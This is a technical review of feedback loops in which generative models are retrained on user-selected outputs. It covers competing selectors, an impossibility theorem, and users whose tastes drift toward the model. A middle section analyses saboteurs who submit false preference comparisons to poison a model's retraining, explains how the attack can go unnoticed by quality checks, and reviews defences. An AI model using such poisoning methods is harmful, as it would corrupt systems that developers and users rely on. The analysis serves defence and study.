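With very large pools and one selection each per round, the order of selection has no lasting effect, because multiplying by exp(r_O) and then by exp(r_P) gives the same result as the reverse. Just after the owner's selection, the model's distribution is closer to the owner's taste, but the public's next selection removes that difference.

When pools are small, whoever selects first has an advantage. Consider a case where A and B each make up half of the output, the owner prefers A by 1, the public prefers B by 1, and both choose from pairs. The owner's selection raises A from 50 to 61.6 percent. Only pairs containing both A and B offer a choice, and these have now fallen from 50 to 47 percent of all pairs. The public's selection therefore takes back only 10.9 of the 11.6 points that A gained, and A ends the first round at 50.6 percent. The gain accumulates,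 and after 25 rounds A makes up 91 percent of the output. If the public selects first, B reaches 91 percent instead.

Selecting first gives only a limited advantage. When the developer goes first, A takes over only if it starts above 44 percent, and B wins from a lower start. The advantage also weakens as pools grow. A small advantage can decide the outcome in this example because the two sides' tastes are exactly balanced. In the earlier example with a compromise, the summed rewards differ by a full unit, and C wins whoever selects first.

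### The simulations

Falahati and colleagues simulated the game on points in the plane and on short texts, using formulas to represent the preferences of the developer and the public. In the plane, each side had a circle of radius 1. Its reward was 1 for points inside the circle and minus twice the distance from the circle's edge for points outside. The first dataset contained 1,000 points spread evenly over a square with sides of length 10. In each of 100 rounds, the developer selected 100 points, with its rewards doubled so that it favored high-reward points more strongly. The team fitted a mixture of normal distributions to these points and used it to generate 200 new points, from which the public selected 50 for the dataset.

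The points gathered inside the circles when the circles coincided, and in the overlap when the centres were 1.5 apart. Only about five of the original 1,000 points would have fallen in that overlap, so the fitted model must have filled it with new points, which exact copying could not have done.

In the third case, the centres were 3 apart, which left a gap of 1 between the circles. The points ended in the owner's circle, on the side the public preferred. This agrees with asymmetric refinement but doesn't test it against simple multiplication, because no position is a good compromise between the two rewards. The table compares three positions on the line between the centres.

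| Position | Owner's reward | Public's reward | Sum | Sum with the owner's reward doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edge of the owner's circle | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| halfway across the gap | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| edge of the public's circle | −2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

Adding the rewards, with the owner's doubled, also predicts the near edge of the owner's circle. If the public's choices were equally sharp, the two edges would tie, but the small samples would give the owner an advantage. Starting from equal numbers at both edges, the owner's selection would shift the odds to about 400 to 1 in favour of its own edge. A batch of 200 new points would then contain on average half a point at the public's edge, so the public could rarely choose what it preferred. An informative test would need a region that both sides like nearly as much as their favourites.

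For text, the team used GPT-2 and rewarded texts with particular word counts. They started with 10,000 sentences from WikiText-2, filtered by length. In each round, the owner selected 1,000 texts, and the team fine-tuned the model on them and generated 2,000 responses. The public then selected 1,000 of these. When both sides wanted exactly four words, the average length reached four within ten rounds. When they wanted overlapping ranges of lengths, the average settled between three and four.

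With disjoint ranges, the average moved first toward the owner's range and then upward, to about four words. Falahati and colleagues interpret this as the public refining the result within the owner's range. However, the paper is inconsistent about what that range was. In the description of the experiment, the owner wants one to three words and the public five or six, so four words is a compromise outside both ranges. In the caption to the results, the owner wants three or four, so four is the part of the owner's range closest to the public's. The experiment supports asymmetric refinement only if the caption is right. The average also doesn't show how much the lengths vary, since a model that writes three words half the time and five the other half has the same average as one that always writes four.

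### The impossibility theorem

According to the paper's abstract, no recursive selection by the Bradley–Terry model can at once preserve diversity, give the developer and the public equal influence, and be independent of the starting model. Each condition is easiest to understand from a retraining loop that violates it.

A loop preserves diversity if both sides' favourites remain in the output permanently. The loop that ends at the compromise C does not preserve diversity, even though it treats the two sides alike. The two sides have equal influence if the outcome stays the same when the public selects first and the owner second. The loop with pairs does not give them equal influence, because from an even start the first selector's favourite takes over.

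A loop can meet the other two conditions and still depend on the starting model. If A and B again have rewards of (2, 0) and (0, 2), with very large pools and no compromise, every round multiplies both outputs by the same factor, so their proportions never change. A model that starts with 80 percent A and 20 percent B will still produce them in those proportions after a hundred rounds, whoever selects first.

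Unlike the abstract, the formal theorem covers only what the paper calls asymmetric sequential mechanisms, in which one side acts before the other, and it requires Pareto optimality instead of diversity. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other distribution gives one side a higher average reward without giving the other a lower one. A model that produces only A meets this condition without any diversity, since nothing else is as good for the owner. If C is available, a model that produces A half the time and B half the time keeps both favourites but is not Pareto optimal, because it gives each side an average of 1 and C would give each 1.5. Proving impossibility for one set of conditions therefore does not prove it for the other.

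Simple multiplication with large pools is nearly a counterexample to the formal theorem. The order of selection doesn't affect the outcome, and the outputs with the highest sum are Pareto optimal, because any change that helped one side without hurting the other would raise the sum. If a single output has the highest sum, the loop reaches it from every starting model that can produce it. Independence from the starting model fails only when outputs tie, as A and B do without C. The theorem requires a unique outcome for every pair of preferences, so these ties are enough for it to hold, but they are a narrow basis for a general claim about fairness. If "asymmetric" instead means that the order changes the outcome, equal influence fails by definition and the other two conditions are unnecessary.

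A strict definition of independence also covers starting models that give some outputs zero probability. A loop that copies its selected data exactly and receives no fresh data cannot be independent in this sense, because those outputs never appear. The abstract's claim is then true of all such loops, but the reason is unrelated to the conflict between owner and public.

### How the later result on diversity fits in

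*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* considers a loop in which one of two rewards, chosen at random, governs each selection, and proves that both sides' favourites can last. This seems to contradict the impossibility stated in the earlier abstract. If both rewards are equally likely, the pools are very large and the only outputs are A and B, the loop ends at half A and half B from every start that contains both. It therefore preserves diversity, treats both sides alike and doesn't depend on the initial proportions. The impossibility can hold for all loops with Bradley–Terry selection only if independence means something stricter than this.

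The later result does not meet the independence condition in that stricter sense, because the first model must already produce both sides' favourites. The first model also determines the proportions among tied favourites. If 90 percent of its dogs are brown and neither side cares about colour, 90 percent will also be brown in the limit.

The formal theorem does not cover this loop, since random alternation has no first mover. If one applies its conditions anyway, Pareto optimality can fail. Suppose both sides give C a reward of 1.4 instead of 1.5, just below the 1.43 that a compromise needs to survive alternation between two equal groups. C then disappears, and A and B end with half each. Each side gets an average reward of 1, although a model that produced only C would give each 1.4. When the owner and the public select in turn from large pools, C wins because it has the highest combined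 reward, and A and B disappear. Random alternation therefore preserves more variety in this case, but selecting in sequence gives both sides a higher average reward.

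## Some selections are dishonest

Some people pick outputs that they don't want the next model to imitate. Wei and Zhang consider two companies competing for the same users, one of which hires people to choose bad outputs on the other's service. In a plain-language summary, they give the example of people who repeatedly "like" low-quality content. The targeted company retrains on these choices, and its model drifts away from what its real users want. The hired people don't need access to the company's data or systems because they use the same buttons as everyone else.

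### How hostile choices change the users' reward

In the model, a fraction φ of selections follows a hostile reward r̃, and the rest follow the users' reward r. Both kinds obey the Luce rule. For very large pools the update is

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · [ (1 − φ) · exp(r(x))/M + φ · exp(r̃(x))/M̃ ],

where M and M̃ are the averages of exp(r) and exp(r̃) under the current model. This has the same form as the update for two groups with different tastes, except that the hostile reward may change from round to round as the rival adapts.

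Multiplying both sides by exp(r(x)) and summing over all outputs gives the exact change in the users' reward:

Eₜ₊₁[exp(r)] − Eₜ[exp(r)] = (1 − φ) · Varₜ[exp(r)]/M + φ · Covₜ[exp(r), exp(r̃)]/M̃.

The first term is the known gain from a single preference, multiplied by 1 − φ. The covariance in the second term is positive if the saboteurs tend to favour outputs that users like, and negative if they tend to favour outputs that users dislike.

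Lemma 3.3 of Wei and Zhang bounds the change for any pool size K. Let r_max be the highest user reward and r̃_min the lowest hostile reward. The lower bound is

Eₜ₊₁[exp(r)] ≥ Eₜ[exp(r)] + ((K − 1)/K) · [ (1 − φ) · Var/exp(r_max) + φ · Cov/exp(r̃_min) ].

An upper bound has the same form, with r_min and r̃_max in the denominators. Wei and Zhang conclude that the model keeps improving toward the maximum reward if the covariance is positive. If it is negative, they say, convergence is not guaranteed and the reward may oscillate or move away from the maximum.

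The lower bound printed for the first conclusion is valid only when the covariance is negative, because dividing a positive covariance by the smallest value of exp(r̃) overstates the gain. In small pools, hostile choices can also lower the users' reward despite a positive covariance, if the two rewards agree about a few extreme outputs and disagree about most others.

The covariance also depends on the current model, so its sign can change. Suppose the saboteurs promote the users' second-favourite output. While the model still produces mostly bad outputs, the covariance is positive and the reward rises. Once only the two best outputs remain, the covariance is negative, and the model may never reach the maximum reward.

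### Negative covariance does not always mean failure

Take two outputs, A and B. Users prefer A by Δ, and saboteurs prefer B by Δ′, so the covariance is negative for as long as the model produces both. When B is rare and pools are very large, honest choices multiply its share by e^(−Δ) and hostile choices multiply it by e^(Δ′). B therefore survives only if

φ · e^(Δ′) + (1 − φ) · e^(−Δ) > 1.

With φ = 0.2 and both strengths equal to 1, the left side is 0.84, so B eventually loses 16 percent of its share each round and the loop still converges on A. The saboteurs do slow it down. From an even start, A rises to 64, 74 and 81 percent in three rounds, compared with 73, 88 and 95 percent without them.

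Lemma 3.3 is enough to prove this. For two outputs, its lower bound guarantees a rise in every round exactly when the left side of the inequality is below 1. The guarantee depends on the sum of the variance and covariance terms, so Wei and Zhang interpret their lemma too pessimistically when they look only at the sign of the covariance.

Stronger hostility does change the outcome. With φ = 0.2 and Δ = 1, B survives once Δ′ exceeds 1.26, and its final share is

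φ · e^Δ/(e^Δ − 1) − (1 − φ)/(e^(Δ′) − 1).

This gives 19 percent at Δ′ = 2 and never more than 32 percent, even if the saboteurs pick B whenever they can. Weak preferences are easier to sabotage. Saboteurs who make a fifth of the choices and always pick B eliminate A completely if Δ is below 0.22, because honest users often pick B too.

Small pools make it harder to keep a disliked output in the model, as they do with a minority's favourite. With four candidates, φ = 0.2 and Δ = 1, the saboteurs need Δ′ above 2.57, and with pairs no Δ′ is large enough. But with pairs the two outputs cannot coexist, so a successful attack leaves the model producing only the disliked one. If saboteurs make a fifth of the choices and always pick B, then B takes over when Δ is below 0.51 and disappears when Δ is above it.

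People who click at random are much less dangerous. Their reward is the same for every output, so the covariance is zero and they only slow the loop.

### The experiments

Wei and Zhang tested the loop on CIFAR-10 with an artificial preference for some classes over others. A classifier assigned each generated image to one of the ten classes, whose rewards ran from 10 for airplanes down to 1 for trucks in steps of 1. If all classes are equally common, the mean reward is 5.5. In each round the generator produced 50,000 images, and a scoring model trained on pairwise comparisons selected 25,000 of them for retraining. In the attacked runs, 20 percent of the comparisons were false.

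The mean reward rose steadily with honest comparisons but fell round after round with targeted alterations, until the model produced mainly images from the least-liked classes, such as horses and ships. The images remained recognisable and lost little quality, so a developer who checked only image quality could have missed the attack.

Random alterations gave inconsistent results across three runs. The reward rose slightly and then fluctuated in one, kept rising in another, and gradually fell in the third. This is surprising, because flipping a random fifth of the comparisons still leaves the better image winning most of them, so with enough data the scoring model should learn the right order. The variation therefore probably comes from the training of the scoring model or the generator, not from the selection rule.

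CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, gave the same contrast between honest and targeted comparisons. The reward again fell by 1 with each successive class, in an order unrelated to real tastes. Under attack, the model shifted toward classes 60 to 99, and its mean reward fell continuously.

Wei and Zhang also compared several attacks after a single round on the same CIFAR-10 data. The honest run reached a mean reward of 6.36, while the attacked runs ended between 5.47 and 5.65. Producing every class equally often would give 5.5, so most attacks cancelled the first round's improvement without pushing the model below its starting point. The large losses came from repeated rounds of attack. The attacks' results differed little, and a single run of each is not enough to rank them.

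The damage was greater than the theory predicts when a fifth of selections are dishonest. If users chose from pairs and saboteurs always picked the worse image in a fifth of them, exact copying would raise the mean reward from 5.5 to about 6.4 in the first round. Even if the network achieved only the same fraction of the predicted gain as in the honest run, the reward would reach about 6.0. In the long run airplanes would still dominate, because they would be chosen over every other class in more than half of the pairs.

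The difference probably arises because a scoring model made every selection after learning from comparisons, a fifth of which had been altered. The altered comparisons could therefore distort all the choices, instead of producing a mix of honest and hostile selections. The experiment is good evidence that a learned scorer is vulnerable to false comparisons, but it tests Lemma 3.3 only indirectly.

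### Why real data are only a partial defence

When Wei and Zhang mixed real CIFAR-10 images with the attacked selections, the class proportions moved back toward those of the real data rather than toward the users' favourites. The same happened with eight clusters of points in the plane, even when half of the comparisons were false. Real data can steer a model toward users' preferences only where the data already reflect them.

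A calculation shows both effects. Suppose the real data contain A and B equally often, users prefer A by only 0.2, and pools are very large. Saboteurs make a fifth of the choices and always pick B. The table gives A's long-run share.

| Real data in each round | All choices honest | A fifth of choices hostile |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 79% | 29% |
| 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 90% | 51% | 49% |

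With more real data, the attack does less harm, but honest users also have less influence. At 90 percent real data, a successful attack and an honest loop produce almost the same model. In a later comparison of papers on the loop, Wei and colleagues write that real data improves robustness in the 2025 work. This is fair if robustness means limited damage, but robustness in that sense does not mean that users get what they want.

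The theory in the 2025 paper supports a weaker conclusion than the experiments. Lemma 3.4 assumes that the first model matches the real data and that φ stays constant. In terms of the reference share α, its long-run bound is

E[exp(r)] ≥ E_ref[exp(r)] + (φ/α) · Cov_min,

where Cov_min is the lowest covariance in any round. If Cov_min is negative, the bound lies below the reward of the real data. This removes a guarantee but does not prove that the reward falls. With α = 0.5, φ = 0.2, both strengths at 1 and equal shares of A and B in the real data, the covariance is negative, yet A still settles at 61 percent.

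The bound also needs an extra condition, because subtracting a constant from every hostile reward leaves all choices unchanged but shrinks the covariance toward zero. The printed formula would then imply that no attack can succeed. For very large pools and negative covariance, requiring the average of exp(r̃) to be at least 1 in every round is enough.

### Filtering out dishonest selectors

A developer might filter out users whose choices are unusual. Wei and Zhang warn that such filters can remove honest members of a minority, and that an attacker can make false choices look less unusual. Because saboteurs and an honest minority produce the same update, a developer cannot tell from the choices alone which group made them.

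Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) measured this problem for paid raters in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They used two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified spammers: 19 of 123 people who rated harmful language, and 40 of 207 who answered a survey about their work. Three common filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5 percent of raters. Beyond that, the average ratings moved away from those of the honest raters. On the survey data, no filter classified raters more accurately than keeping everyone.

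Most spammers in these datasets looked like honest raters, and those who stood out gave unusually uniform answers, not random ones. Filters that treat disagreement as a sign of spam therefore tended to remove people with minority opinions. The spammers were presumably just trying to save effort, so saboteurs who try to blend in should be even harder to detect.

Other defences look for different signals, but each has a weakness:

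- *Attention.* *Users as Annotators* (2025) infers how attentively each user compares answers and keeps, for example, the top 80 percent. A loose filter lets careless choices through, while a strict one may leave too little data. An attentive saboteur would pass either.
- *Reputation.* *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) gives more weight to people whose past ratings were informative, in the system that adds crowd-written context to posts on the platform X. An attacker could rate honestly for a while to gain weight and then use it on a few targets. A coordinated group could also shift the standard by which the system judges everyone.
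- *Voting patterns.* *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) proposes to detect attackers on public chatbot rankings by their unusual votes. This assumes that honest users have similar preferences.

The leaderboard paper also proposes limiting votes per account, which forces an attacker to create more accounts. This seems the safest of these measures for minorities, because it lowers φ without requiring anyone to judge voters' tastes. It also doesn't have to stop every hostile choice, because with pools of four and Δ = 1, saboteurs who make less than 16 percent of the choices cannot keep a disliked output in the model, however determined they are. Unfortunately, the same threshold applies to an honest minority that likes the output.

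### Training that tolerates false comparisons

Developers can also change how the model learns, without trying to change how users behave. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sorts earlier methods into two families. Some rely on strong, possibly unrealistic assumptions about the errors, such as a known rate of flipped comparisons. Others are designed for the worst plausible data and tend to be too conservative.

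In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) designed a defence against deliberately falsified preferences. It is for direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate scoring model. In the simple class of models they analyse, swapping the preferred and rejected answers shifts a pair's effect on training by a fixed amount. This amount depends only on how different the two answers are, so the developer can calculate it in advance without knowing which pairs were swapped.

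The method then deletes the m comparisons with the largest possible effects, where m is an upper limit on the number of false ones. If the method starts with N comparisons and the largest remaining effect is δ, the surviving false comparisons can shift the average training signal by at most m · δ/(N − m). The guarantee also includes the separate error from deleting honest comparisons. A softer version gives the riskiest comparisons less weight instead of deleting them.

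Yang and colleagues tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons, of which 30 percent were false. When the false comparisons were the ones with the largest effects, deletion reduced the KL divergence from a cleanly trained model from 0.155 to 0.018. Deletion helped much less against a more targeted attack. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the divergence was 0.130, and adding deletion lowered it only to 0.118.

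The developer must also know roughly how many comparisons are false. If m is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards more honest data. When there were few false comparisons, the defence could do more harm than the attack. These tests covered single training runs. In a loop, the method would discard honest data every round. The deleted comparisons would be those between the most different answers, which probably reveal the most about users' broad preferences.

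Raters may also misreport to gain more influence, without intending harm. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one such rater can make an existing training method perform almost arbitrarily badly in the worst case. It also proves that if no rater can ever gain by misreporting, the method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit for k raters. The proof uses a classic result on voting, which says that such a method must either always follow one person or choose between two fixed options.

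Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept a method that leaves raters a small incentive to misreport. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of the output, so exaggerating has little effect. Under additional assumptions, the result approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. But this protection, too, can disadvantage a minority, because a median gives little weight to strong preferences held by fewer than half of the raters.

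## Users whose tastes follow the model

In the loops described so far, users' tastes stayed the same as the model changed. In the loop that Wei and colleagues study, users select outputs by their current tastes, the model learns from the selection, and the tastes then move toward what the new model produces. Without reference data, such a loop can end at an output that users did not favour at the start. With enough reference data, it always ends in the same place, whatever the users' original tastes were.

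### Two updates in each round

Every output x has a vector of features φ(x), such as the probabilities that a classifier assigns to "airplane", "cat" and other classes, scaled to length 1. The users' tastes are a vector w in the same space, with length at most 1. The reward of x is the inner product ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, which is high when x has the features that users currently like. Users choose by the Luce rule, with this reward multiplied by the sharpness τ.

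The model changes as before,

pₜ₊₁(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · pₜ(x) · Hₜ(x),

except that the curation weight Hₜ now depends on the tastes of round t. The tastes then change too:

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) · wₜ + β · φ̄ₜ₊₁.

Here φ̄ₜ₊₁ is the average feature vector of the new model's outputs, and β is the speed at which tastes adapt. At β = 0 tastes are fixed, and at β = 1 users like exactly the mixture the model just produced.

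Suppose A has the features (1, 0) and B has (0, 1), pools are very large, τ = 1, β = 0.5, and there is no reference data. The first model produces A 30 percent of the time, but users prefer A, with tastes of (0.7, 0.3).

In the first round, exp(0.7) is 2.01 and exp(0.3) is 1.35, and their average under the model is 1.55. A's share rises to 0.30 × 2.01/1.55, or 39 percent. The tastes then move halfway toward (0.39, 0.61) and become (0.545, 0.455). The preference for A shrinks from 0.4 to 0.09, so the second round raises A's share only to 41 percent. The tastes again move halfway toward the model's output, and users now slightly prefer B.

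| Round | A's share | Taste for A | Taste for B | A's share if tastes were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 39% |
| 2 | 41% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 49% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.09 | 0.91 | 96% |

From the third round on, the users' choices make B more common, and B's growing share strengthens the taste for B. The result depends on whether the model or the users' tastes change faster. The same start leads to A if β is 0.3 or less. It also leads to A if β stays at 0.5 and τ is 2, because sharper choices change the model before the tastes have moved far.

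### Lock-in without reference data

Wei and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.2 that the model can end up producing only x, for any output x. If it already does and the users' tastes equal φ(x), users can pick nothing else, and x leaves their tastes unchanged. With fixed tastes, a model that produces only a disliked output is also at a fixed point, but adding a small probability of a better output is enough to move it away. When tastes adapt, users come to like x at least as much as anything else, so a small probability of another output normally shrinks to zero.

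Balanced end states, such as half A and half B with evenly divided tastes, also exist but are unstable. In the example, with τ = 1 and β = 0.5, a small imbalance eventually grows by about 39 percent per round.

Theorem 3.3 gives a lead sufficient for x to take over, which the paper calls "winner lock-in". Let γ be the smallest value of 1 − ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩ over all rivals y. It is 1 if x shares no features with any rival. The theorem requires the tastes to lie within γ/4 of φ(x) and the rivals' combined share to be below γ/8, or lower still when pools are small. The reward of x is then at least γ/2 above that of every rival, so selection shrinks the rivals' combined share. The average features of the output therefore stay near φ(x), which keeps the tastes near φ(x) and preserves the lead for the next round, and the rivals' share falls exponentially.

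This condition is demanding, because even at γ = 1, x must start with more than 87.5 percent of the model's output, and with more than 95 percent if users choose from pairs at τ = 1. The theorem therefore covers only models that have nearly collapsed already. In their introduction, Wei and colleagues make the much broader claim that any output with even a slight advantage under current tastes eventually dominates. The example contradicts this claim, because users clearly prefer A at the start, yet A disappears.

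As with fixed tastes, outputs that users cannot distinguish keep the same proportions relative to each other. If users' tastes depend only on class probabilities, the retrained model can therefore end up producing only airplanes, but still many different pictures of them.

The paper also extends the lock-in theorem to continuous spaces, but it assumes too much. Users must keep preferring x to its neighbours even after their tastes have shifted by as much as a neighbour's features differ from those of x. Tastes that had shifted exactly to the neighbour's features would favour the neighbour, so the assumption can hold only if x has no close neighbours, which rules out the continuous case. A real image generator may still collapse, but the theorem does not show that it would reach one particular picture instead of a similar one.

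### What "user-preferred" means when tastes move

In the example, the average reward starts at 0.42. As the model settles on B, the average approaches 1 when measured by the users' current tastes but falls to 0.30 when measured by their original tastes. If the model had settled on A instead, the average reward by current tastes would also have approached 1, so a developer who tracks only satisfaction would see success in both cases.

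Ferbach and colleagues could say that selection optimises human preferences because their users judged every model by one fixed reward. When tastes change, someone has to decide which tastes to judge the model by. Users' original tastes have the advantage that the model did not shape them, but using them means counting it as a loss when people learn to enjoy something unfamiliar. Using their final tastes means approving whatever change occurred. The most appealing standard may be the tastes people would have developed without the model. Nobody can observe these directly, but researchers can estimate them in an experiment with an unexposed control group. Wei and colleagues ask designers to name the features they want to preserve, rather than choosing among these standards.

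Users' factual beliefs can also follow a model, but unlike tastes, they can be shown to be wrong by measurement. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models N − 1 users and one chatbot who all estimate the same unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and also consults the chatbot, which has formed its estimate from the users' estimates. Users treat the chatbot's answer as independent evidence, so they count their own views twice. If the chatbot gives each user's estimate the weight λ₁ and users give the chatbot's estimate the weight λ₂, the group converges on the truth as long as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1. Above 1, the group becomes confident of a wrong value. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for this to happen. An outsider with better measurements could still show the group that it is wrong.

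### Reference data and the single end state

Write η = 1 − α for the curated share of the training data. Theorem 3.9 says that the model and the tastes together converge to one end state, from any start, if

η · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ) · (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ · e^(4τ).

L_p limits how much one round of selection can enlarge a difference between two models, and L_w limits how much a difference in tastes can change the selected data. Under the condition, the combined update is a contraction, so differences in the starting model and starting tastes both shrink toward zero.

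The theorem's constants are so large that it allows very little curated data. At τ = 1, L_p is 139 and L_w is 109, so the theorem allows 0.28 percent curated data. At τ = 5, the value in the paper's experiments, L_p + 2L_w is about 10.7 billion, and the theorem allows roughly one curated item in ten billion. Even when users pick at random, the theorem requires η to be below one sixth, although any amount of reference data would be enough in that case.

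The proof works with smaller constants. The contraction argument for fixed tastes shows that K can replace L_p. And if the tastes shift by a distance δ, no reward changes by more than δ. Users multiply rewards by τ when they choose, so the choice within a pool shifts by at most τδ/2 in total variation, and τ/2 can replace L_w. The condition becomes

η · (K + τ) < 1.

With pools of four, this allows 20 percent curated data at τ = 1 and 11 percent at τ = 5.

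In the two-output example, if the reference data contain A and B equally often and pools are very large, the loop has a single end state exactly when η, the share of curated data, is at most 1/(1 + τ/2). This limit is 67 percent at τ = 1 and 29 percent at τ = 5. Above it, the loop can end with mostly A or mostly B, depending on where it starts.

A single end state also means that whoever chooses the reference data influences what people end up liking, as well as what the model produces. With η = 0.5 and τ = 1, users in the example start out preferring A but end up indifferent between A and B, and the two end with equal shares. If users' tastes had stayed fixed, A would have settled at 59 percent. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of steering is value-neutral and that someone could use it to filter out particular content.

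### The experiments

The team ran the loop with three generators and used classifiers in place of human users. The features were the classifier's class probabilities, τ was 5, β was 0.01, and selection followed the rule for very large pools. In the main experiment, an image generator produced 10,000 CIFAR-10-style images per round, and the team fine-tuned it on 5,000 selected images. The table shows runs without reference data.

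| Generator | Initial taste | Rounds | Final share of the favoured class |
|---|---|---|---|
| flow-matching image model, CIFAR-10 | airplanes | 20 | over 95% |
| DDPM (a diffusion model), CIFAR-10 | airplanes | 10 | 58–59% |
| GPT-2, AG News (news in four subjects) | sports | 10 | over 90% |

In the main experiment, airplanes started at about 10 percent. With exact copying, they would have reached 94 percent in the first round. Their share rose even more slowly in the DDPM runs. The model's images became blurry over the rounds, so the classifier recognised them less confidently and selection weakened. Three independent runs gave very similar results.

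When the initial taste was for cats, the main generator drifted toward cats instead. Wei and colleagues present this as lock-in that depends on the starting point, but fixed tastes would have produced the same two outcomes. At β = 0.01, the original tastes still make up 82 percent of w after 20 rounds. A test of co-evolution would need to start with a model that leans against the users' initial tastes, as in the two-output example.

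In a run with β = 0.3, users' tastes quickly moved toward the model's output, which was still varied. This weakened selection and slowed the increase in airplanes. As airplanes became more common, tastes shifted back toward them and the output continued to concentrate. The run confirms that the feedback can either slow concentration or reinforce it, though airplanes had an advantage from the start.

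With 90 percent real images, the proportions of the classes stayed close to equal whether users initially favoured airplanes or cats. This supports the claim that reference data stabilise the model's output. The users' tastes in the two runs were still about 82 percent as far apart as at the start, so the result does not show that tastes converge.

With half real images, airplanes levelled off at around 50 percent. The update equations also give about 50 percent if each image counts fully as one class and tastes have time to adapt. By symmetry, they allow an end state with 50 percent cats, and a similar one for every other class. These lopsided end states disappear only when curated data falls below about 43 percent. The run with 10 percent curated data therefore seems to lie well inside the range where the loop has a single end state, though far outside the range the theorem covers.

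### Choosing reference data at the lowest cost

Since reference data affect the end state so strongly, Wei and colleagues ask how a developer can protect chosen features as cheaply as possible. The developer sets a minimum for each protected feature and a price for each kind of training example. Finding the true end state for every possible mixture would be slow, so the method assumes the worst case, in which the users' selections contribute as little as possible to the protected features. For classes of images, the requirement then becomes

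α · p_ref(class) ≥ the minimum share.

For a given α, finding the lowest-cost mixture is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. The method solves it for a series of α values and keeps the lowest-cost solution.

In the test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to make up at least 8 percent of the output while users favoured airplanes. Each image of these four classes cost 25 to 30 units, compared with 1 to 16 for the other classes. Each training set had 5,000 images.

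| Reference data | Curated share | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| all classes equally | 20% | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| chosen by the method | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

In the chosen mixture, 400 images of each protected class (8 percent of 5,000) cost 44,000 units, and the other 43 units buy 43 automobiles as filler. The uniform mixture costs 65,600 units because it contains the same 400 images of each protected class plus 400 of each of the other six classes, which cost 21,600. Nearly all of the saving comes from leaving out those six classes.

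The saving is probably less than a third, because the team tried only two uniform mixtures. Interpolating between them suggests that one with about two thirds real images would just meet the minimum, at a cost of around 55,000. The method also protects only the classes that the designer names, and can lose the others. The chosen mixture contains no birds, cats, deer or dogs, and users who favour airplanes rarely pick these, so in theory these classes disappear.

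The guarantee for the named classes is stronger than the paper suggests. Wei and colleagues derive it for a loop with a single end state, but at 67 percent curated data and τ = 5 the equations allow more than one. Depending on where it starts, the loop could end with mostly airplanes or mostly frogs. The guarantee still holds because the reference images supply the required 8 percent in every round, whatever users pick.

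The method depends on exact copying, and GPT-2 copied poorly. The team wanted world news to make up at least 15 percent of the model's output. In earlier runs the model had reached only about 37.5 percent of the predicted level, so they raised the planning target to 40 percent. World news then made up at least 40 percent of the training data but only 14 percent of the output, so the method missed its goal. It cost 26,250 units. A uniform mixture with the same amount of reference data cost 19,688 units and reached 12 percent.

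### Evidence that people's tastes follow AI output

Wei and colleagues cite three studies to support their assumption that tastes drift toward the model. Two mainly show that AI changes what people write while they are using it. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Compared with stories by writers who got no such ideas, these writers' stories scored higher for creativity and enjoyment but were more alike.

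Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 randomly chosen participants access to a chatbot. Those who relied on it heavily wrote neutral essays 68.9 percent more often than the control group. They rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the control group did, but were about as satisfied with them. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so part of the difference may reflect who became a heavy user.

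In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set to favour one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and their answers in a later survey. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) reported experiments with 1,401 people, which found that interacting with biased AI systems increased the bias in people's own judgements more than interacting with other people did.

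*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest match to the loop's assumption. In its preregistered experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. When they had to choose between the two words, they chose the chatbot's 63 percent of the time. If people otherwise liked both words equally, this corresponds to a reward difference of 0.53 under the Luce rule. Only 3 percent of participants noticed the pattern. The experiment shows that brief exposure changes later choices, but not that the change lasts beyond the session.

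Yakura and colleagues also looked for lasting change in 824,634 podcast episodes with unscripted conversation. They used words that ChatGPT does not favour to estimate how word use would have changed without it. In science and technology podcasts, "delve", a word that early versions of ChatGPT favoured, was used about 44 percent more than estimated 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Sports podcasts showed no such rise. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also finds a moderate rise in most AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but cautions that some of these words may already have been spreading.

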